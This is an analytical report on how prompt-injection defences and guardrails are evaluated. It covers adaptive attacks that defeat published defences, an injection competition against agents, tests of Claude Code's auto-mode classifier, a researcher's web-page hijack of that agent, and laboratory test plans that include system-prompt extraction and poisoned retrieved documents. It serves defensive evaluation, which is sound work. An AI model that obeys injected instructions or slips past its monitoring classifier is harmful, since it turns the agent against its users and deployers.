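The 15 attempts in Anthropic's comparison came from a list fixed before the test began. A real attacker can learn from each failure and revise the attack in response to the defence. The formula does not cover these adaptive attacks, because p can rise from one attempt to the next.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 recently published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) documents successful evasions in a study of detectors that included Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. In the study's baseline test, Prompt Shield had flagged 89.7% of the jailbreaks and 58.9% of the injections.

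The first result shows that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks can be weak evidence of protection against persistent attackers. It does not estimate how often criminals succeed, because Nasr and colleagues are specialists, many of them at leading AI companies, who spent considerable resources on their attacks. They also tested research defences, so the 90% figure does not apply directly to commercial products.

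Evidence from less specialised attackers is more mixed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier round of the competition behind Anthropic's comparison. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see how a model responded and try again, yet successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that the group became more efficient. That does not rule out learning by individuals, since participants moved between models and scenarios and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence.

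The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit for attacks on a single turn of a conversation, because participants knew far more about the agent's task than most attackers would.

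### Claude Code's auto mode

In the older set-up of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users approved commands one at a time. In auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks any it flags as dangerous, and a separate detector scans tool outputs for injected instructions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

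Zero successes in 72 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%, using the rule of three at 95% confidence. Treating all 720 runs as independent would lower that limit to 0.4%, but running one scenario ten times provides little information about the others. If the true rate were 4%, an attacker who tried 50 different scenarios of the same kind would have an 87% chance of succeeding in at least one.

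Even the 4% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not tune its product to them. But the attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them to get past auto mode. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

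The test is also very weak evidence of how much protection auto mode added. With permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The test is better evidence for OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review. Attacks on GPT 5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access (137 successes) and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review (42 successes).

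The day after Anthropic published the result, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) asked for "more independent confirmation". He accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action but doubted that it could stop every kind of injection.

Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it succeeded in up to 80% of attempts. The samples were very small. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) reports that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a variant succeeded in three of five and four of five. Three in five is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, and Rehberger cautioned against reading the figures as a general success rate.

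The imprecision matters less than it would in a comparison of products, because even at a 15% success rate, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 80% of the time. The result is consistent with the commissioned test, since Trajectory Labs measured how often a set of prepared attacks worked, while Rehberger looked for one that did. A deployer who read 0.00% as the chance of a successful attack would have been badly misled, although Anthropic had not claimed this. It wrote in its announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. It told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed.

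### What filters still achieve

Defenders of filters reply that a filter can be useful without stopping every attacker, because it blocks common attacks and makes others harder to carry out. Fixed tests reasonably support the claim about common attacks. One of the cloud platforms that Unit 42 tested blocked 91% of a public set of jailbreaks and 0.6% of harmless prompts. Many attackers presumably reuse jailbreaks they find online, and a fixed list is a fair test of protection against those attackers.

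A filter can also work better than asking people to approve commands. In an experiment described in Anthropic's auto mode announcement, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Nobody was trying to get the commands past the classifier, so this is evidence about careless approval rather than about determined attackers.

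Most evidence that filters make attackers work harder comes from vendors. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the auto mode classifier and passed its successful attacks to Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. The miss rate across Apollo's two sets of attacks, one of which Anthropic never saw, then fell from 12% to 7%. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs an average of 1/p attempts to succeed, where p is the miss rate, so the average would rise from about eight to 14. The chance of success within ten attempts would fall from 72% to 52%, a smaller proportional drop than in the miss rate.

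In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic also compares its models with and without guardrails. The figures below are for models that reason before answering. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser test, each attack by professional testers was tried ten times.

| Test and model | Successful attempts, without and with guardrail | Scenarios breached at least once, without and with guardrail |
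|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13 of 40, 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 0.41% | 8 of 40, 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 5.11% | 7 of 14, 8 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70%, 0% | 11 of 129, 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Mythos 5 | 29.7%, 0% | 71 of 129, 0 of 129 |

The browser results are the best evidence for the defenders. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in more than half of the scenarios when it ran on its own and in none with auto mode, so the guardrail clearly stopped attacks that would otherwise have worked. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* overstates the result, since zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true attack success rate of about 2%. Anthropic calls this evaluation adaptive, but it uses prepared environments that already contain the attacks.

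In the other two tests, the guardrail was a detector that scans tool outputs. It cut the number of coding scenarios in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded from 13 to four but made no clear difference for Mythos 5. For Opus 4.8 in computer use, it reduced the share of successful attempts but not the number of scenarios breached, so an attacker with 200 attempts was about as likely as before to succeed at least once. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, concludes from the same system card that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". The figures Schneier quotes describe the models' own resistance, so they support his conclusion about models more than they support it about filters.

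Extra attempts are risky for an attacker only if somebody notices them. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. If a deployer suspends an account after three flagged prompts, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has only a 3% chance of getting through first. But at a 1% false-positive rate, a customer who sends 300 harmless messages would also collect three flags on average. Suspending accounts doesn't stop indirect injections, because the attacker may not have an account. An attacker may not need to practise on the deployer's system either, because Prompt Guard 2 is free to download and failed attempts on a private copy raise no alerts.

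## Testing laboratories, paid tests and shared standards

Deployers who trust neither a vendor's benchmark nor a rival's can turn to commercial testing laboratories, which have tested antivirus software and firewalls for decades. These laboratories attack every product in the same way and publish scores. Much of their income can come from the companies whose products they test. A vendor may commission a test of its own product, pay to join a group test, or buy the right to advertise a good score from a test the laboratory funded itself.

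Vendors also have some choice about which tests they enter. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos joined PIVOT, a programme run by the British laboratory SE Labs, while MITRE's evaluations were facing changes. A vendor that commissions a test can usually withhold a bad result, so published commissioned results are probably better than average.

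The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body of vendors and laboratories, has a standard for conducting tests. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a plan for a group test of guardrails, includes the attestations a laboratory makes when it follows that standard. The laboratory promises to announce the test on AMTSO's website, treat all products equally, and disclose its funding, any material conflicts of interest and any known unfairness in the design. It may charge vendors to participate, but not just for being test subjects. The plan also sets out how vendors can dispute their results.

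These rules make a test fairer and easier to scrutinise, but they don't ensure that its score is accurate, because AMTSO does not choose the attacks or check the labels. SecureIQLab accepts sole responsibility for the content of its plan.

### SecureIQLab's group test

SecureIQLab, a laboratory in Austin, Texas, finished its test plan on 4 March 2026. It considered 18 vendors, including Check Point (for Lakera), F5, Google, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and HiddenLayer, but not Microsoft or Amazon. The list also includes Lasso and Prompt Security, which don't appear in the published results of the Edinburgh study. SecureIQLab allows for buying products that vendors don't volunteer, which would solve the access problem that limited the Edinburgh researchers.

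The plan has 32 scenarios. Twenty-four are attacks or failures at three layers, and eight test for false positives:

| Part of the test | Scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input security | 8 | Direct, indirect and disguised prompt injection; payment-card numbers; floods of requests |
| Output security | 13 | Leaked personal data; destructive database commands; extraction of the system prompt; invented citations |
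| Retrieval firewall | 3 | Documents with hidden instructions or false information that the application later retrieves |
| False positives | 8 | Security training material; quoted attacks sent for analysis; 16-digit numbers that are not card numbers |

The false-positive scenarios are well-chosen, ordinary office tasks that resemble attacks, such as asking what a system command does or summarising a long contract. Like NotInject, they test for over-defence, but with more realistic text. But the plan does not give the number of prompts per scenario. A laboratory would need about 300 harmless prompts with no false alarms to support a claimed false-positive rate below 1%.

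A product's overall score will also be hard to compare with a vendor's detection rate for prompt injection, because the score includes functions such as limiting the number of requests per user and spotting invented citations. A product can be good at both and poor at detecting injections. A deployer worried about injected emails would need the results for the individual scenarios.

SecureIQLab plans to test each product with its vendor's recommended default settings, without custom tuning, and to disclose any exceptions. This would avoid one problem with comparing the outside tests of 2024 to 2026, which used different settings. The products' false-positive rates may still differ, because one vendor's default, such as Check Point's for Lakera, may be much stricter than another's.

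#### Scores, disputes and withdrawals

A product earns 100% for blocking an attack and logging it, 75% for blocking it without a useful log, 25% for logging it but letting it through, and nothing if it does neither. Credit for logging makes sense for companies that investigate incidents, but it makes the score differ from the share of attacks stopped. A product that blocked and logged 60% of attacks and only logged the rest would score 70%, while one that blocked 90% without logging any would score 67.5%. The scoring table has no entry for blocking a harmless request, and the plan does not give the weights SecureIQLab will use to combine the scenarios.

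Vendors have two weeks after receiving their results to dispute them with evidence, but SecureIQLab makes the final decision. It will retest a product if the vendor shows that the product was misconfigured, and will apply any change in scoring to every vendor.

A vendor can ask to withdraw at any time before the dispute phase ends, even after seeing its results. But SecureIQLab will consider only three grounds: the product is outside the test's scope, it is not generally available, or publishing the results would not serve the public interest. A vendor that withdraws after testing will appear as "Tested, not published", so readers will know that a result is missing, which they seldom know about commissioned tests. Vendors can also decline some parts of the test in advance, and SecureIQLab says it will disclose those gaps too.

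No vendor is funding the test, but vendors can buy marketing rights to their results afterwards. Vendors with good scores are the most likely to buy, so a laboratory earns more if more of them do well. SecureIQLab has nevertheless published poor results. In a self-funded test of cloud firewalls, it reported a 62-point gap across 12 vendors, and it also offered reprints and badge licences for that test.

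SecureIQLab also states that it has no known conflicts of interest in how it selected vendors, but this statement does not cover other business with them. F5, one of the 18 vendors, had engaged the laboratory for a separate evaluation and announced the result less than three weeks after the date on the plan. There is no sign that this affected the group test, but readers of the final report should know about the relationship.

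AMTSO's official listing for the test, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), records that vendors received notice on 23 March and gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date. The July date comes from SecureIQLab's original timetable and does not show that the report came out. SecureIQLab does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026, and the download page for its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* offers only the test plan. The test is numbered TP193 in AMTSO's listing and TP158 in the plan, so a search for the results needs to include both numbers.

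### F5's score of 98.36%

F5 (2026) announced on 23 March that its AI Guardrails product had achieved a "security score" of 98.36% in the separate evaluation. The score is the share of attack payloads the product blocked (19,356 of 19,679), so it does not seem to include the partial credit that SecureIQLab's group test gave for logging.

F5 says on its download page for the evaluation that it "engaged" SecureIQLab to do the work. That is the usual word for a commissioned test, although F5 doesn't say outright that it paid. F5 also says it had no part in designing or running the test, which means SecureIQLab chose the payloads. F5 doesn't give the product's version or settings in either place, or say whether it advised the laboratory on them.

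F5 reports no false-positive rate for this evaluation and mentions no harmless inputs, so a deployer cannot tell what precision to expect. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, a filter that detected 98.36% of attacks would have a precision of about 50% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 9% at 1%, and 1% at 10%.

The test used so many payloads that, if they were independent, the score's margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points either way. But laboratories often produce this many payloads by varying a smaller set of attacks, and F5 does not say how many distinct attacks there were. The margin also covers only payloads like those in the test, whereas F5 promises on the download page that it blocks manipulation "regardless of how sophisticated the attack". On the same page, F5 rounds 19,679 test cases up to "20K+".

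F5 published block rates for six of the ten categories of attack. It reports that the product blocked 99.7% of attempts to produce toxic output, 99.3% of prompt injections and 98.7% of attempts to make an agent exceed its authority, but 95.7% of attacks in a category it calls unsafe outputs.

These figures are far above the 30.0% that the product's predecessor, CalypsoAI Moderator, detected in the 2024 Edinburgh study when given only the prompt. The product may have improved greatly since then, or the laboratory may have used easier attacks or stricter settings. Nobody has published a test of both versions on the same prompts, so it is unknown how much each of these explains the difference.

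F5's other results from SecureIQLab show how much the choice of test matters, even at the same laboratory. In a second evaluation, announced on the same day, SecureIQLab tested F5's web application firewall, which filters traffic to websites, with and without AI Guardrails. F5 reports that the firewall alone stopped 19% of attacks on language models and the two together stopped 97%, including 95% of prompt injections. In August, F5 (2026) reported a third result, from a group test of web firewalls that included two categories of attack on language models.

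| Evaluation | Set-up | Prompt injections blocked | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI Guardrails | 99.33% | None reported |
| March 2026 | Web firewall with AI Guardrails | 95% | Included, but F5 gives a false-positive result only for the web firewall |
| August 2026 | Web firewall service | 100% | 35 test cases |

The product missed 0.67% of prompt injections in the first evaluation and 5% in the second, even with the help of a firewall. An attacker with ten independent attempts would have about a 6.5% chance of success at the lower rate and a 40% chance at the higher one. F5 does not say how many prompt injections the second evaluation included, so some of the difference may be due to chance. F5 advertises both results but displays the 98.36% more prominently in its announcement.

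Only the second evaluation includes a baseline, which is a clear advantage. SecureIQLab first measured protection without the guardrail, so it could show that AI Guardrails stopped attacks the firewall would have let through.

The perfect score in August is less impressive than it looks. TechTarget's *12 cloud WAAP solutions ranked* (2026) notes that nine of the 12 products had perfect scores against these attacks, so this part of the test was too easy to distinguish between those nine. F5 does not mention AI Guardrails in its August announcement. If the web firewall was working alone, its score on language-model attacks rose from 19% to 100% in about five months, and F5 doesn't explain how. The test had only 35 harmless cases. If each was a single request, a product that allowed all of them could still have a false-positive rate of about 8%.

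### NSS Labs and its planned test

NSS Labs, also in Austin, is preparing a rival test. On 18 March 2026 it published two white papers, written with F5, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, on how companies should evaluate AI security. The first argues that securing the model alone is not enough, and the second lists questions for buyers to ask vendors. The second paper's contents list, on the page for F5's *Evaluating enterprise AI security*, includes sections on quantitative criteria and on preparing for independent validation. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that NSS Labs argues many companies' AI systems fail basic adversarial tests, but does not report how many systems that conclusion covers.

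Five days before F5 published its 98.36% score, Ian Lauth, a marketing director at the company, wrote in *Setting the standard* (2026) that there are no broadly accepted, rigorous standards for checking whether AI security controls work. He added that buyers struggle to tell good controls from "good marketing".

All three of NSS Labs' collaborators sell guardrails. They know the products and attacks well, but they also have an interest in criteria that suit what they already sell. NSS Labs can limit their influence by accepting comments from buyers and other vendors, and it invited both to ask for a draft of its test method.

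NSS Labs (2026) plans to score what it calls AI Protection Systems on seven dimensions, including prompt attacks, data leaks, the accuracy of policy enforcement, the security of agents' tool calls, and the effect on speed. It expects to run hundreds of thousands of test cases, with the test-equipment maker Keysight as its lead partner. False positives are not a separate dimension, although the accuracy of policy enforcement may include them. NSS Labs did not say in its announcement whether vendors would pay to take part.

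It planned to publish the method in April 2026. It does not appear to have published any results by early December.

NSS Labs' earlier work on firewalls suggests what such a test could achieve. In November 2025 it reported scores ranging from 46.37% to 99.59% for seven products. It used 6,481 harmless samples, enough to support a false-positive rate below 0.05% if a product flagged none of them. Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks both received a "Caution" rating because attackers could get past their firewalls by disguising traffic. Both companies issued new versions within days and had a "Recommended" rating by 25 November.

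Customers of those two companies clearly benefited. The retest is weaker evidence of how the products would handle new attacks, because the vendors knew which weaknesses they had to fix. Retesting a guardrail would have the same limitation if its vendor had retrained it on the prompts it missed.

### AMTSO's draft guidelines for agents

SecureIQLab's plan excludes products that protect only AI agents. AMTSO published a first draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products*, which covers such products, on 18 June 2026. The draft's 14 contributors include employees of security vendors, such as Gen Digital and F-Secure, and of laboratories, such as AV-TEST and SecureIQLab. None is listed as working for Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Check Point or F5.

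AMTSO's main recommendation is to judge a product by whether it prevents harm, at any stage. If a poisoned email reaches the agent but the product blocks the agent's attempt to send customer records to a stranger, the product should get full credit. If another product raises an alert only after the records have gone, the tester should record a detection but not a prevention. In a test that counts only flagged prompts, the first product would get no credit and the second might get full credit.

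Before testing a product, the tester should run every attack without it. An attack normally counts only if it causes harm when nothing blocks it. Ideally the tester repeats this check afterwards, in case a model update has changed the outcome. If the model refuses an attack on its own, the product gets no credit. In the auto mode test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on Anthropic's latest models hardly ever succeeded, even without protection. A tester following these rules would probably have excluded nearly all of those attacks or recorded them as refusals by the model.

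The same rule is a problem for detectors such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which look for attempted attacks whether or not they succeed. AMTSO suggests that a payload that can't cause harm may still be useful as a harmless control. A tester who used failed injections this way would record a false positive when Prompt Guard 2 detected one, even though Meta designed it to do so. The set of valid attacks would also shrink as models improve, and two laboratories that used different models would test products on different attacks.

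AMTSO asks testers to report false positives separately from attack scores, and to break them down by type of work where that helps. Its examples are legitimate tasks that look risky, such as an analyst's database query, an approved bulk export or a developer's request to scan for leaked passwords. It also asks testers to measure delays and count how often a product interrupts people for approval. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so testers should repeat runs where this affects the result and publish the spread of outcomes.

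A report should include the product's version and settings, the model and tools the agent used, and the number and origin of the scenarios in each category. If vendors supplied attacks, no single vendor's should dominate. Testers should also keep the prompts and logs long enough for vendors to check them. F5's public account of its 98.36% score includes the total number of payloads and some results by category, but not the settings, the version or any false positives. F5's test came before the draft guidelines and was not only about agents, so these omissions don't break any rule, but a report that followed the guidelines would tell a deployer much more.

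AMTSO's draft lets each laboratory decide how many harmless tasks to include, how many times to repeat a run, and whether to compare products at a set false-positive rate. The draft does not ask testers to revise their attacks after a product blocks them, so a product could do well in a compliant test and still fail against a persistent attacker. AMTSO describes the document as a practical first version and expects the field to change quickly.

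### Accuracy claims and the law

AMTSO's guidelines are voluntary, but companies that advertise in the United States must obey the ban on deceptive advertising, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If it says that tests support a figure, it must have those tests, but it doesn't have to publish them. A guardrail vendor that advertises a percentage without supporting details may therefore have good evidence that customers never see.

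In April 2025 the FTC applied this principle to Workado, which sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI model had written a text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado had also said that it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing effectively.

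Workado settled, and the FTC made its order final in August 2025. Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It also had to notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance.

A guardrail vendor that measured its detection rate on chat prompts and advertised it to companies building email agents would make a mistake similar to Workado's. But no court ruled on the Workado case, the order binds only Workado, and the FTC did not prescribe a number of test inputs or a false-positive rate. A claim like F5's, which names the laboratory and gives the number of payloads, is easier to defend than an unexplained "98% accurate", provided customers do not take it as a forecast for their own applications.

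The FTC's endorsement guides are also relevant to commissioned tests. They give the example of a drug company that pays a substantial share of the cost of a study designed and run by an outside organisation. Under the guides, the company should disclose the payment when it advertises the findings, because people might give the findings less weight if they knew about it. F5 says on its download page that it engaged SecureIQLab, but its announcement calls the laboratory independent and does not mention who paid.

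The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over the advertised accuracy of a guardrail. Perhaps the closest parallel in security is its 2024 case against Evolv, which makes scanners for the entrances of schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that Evolv misled customers about how well the scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items.
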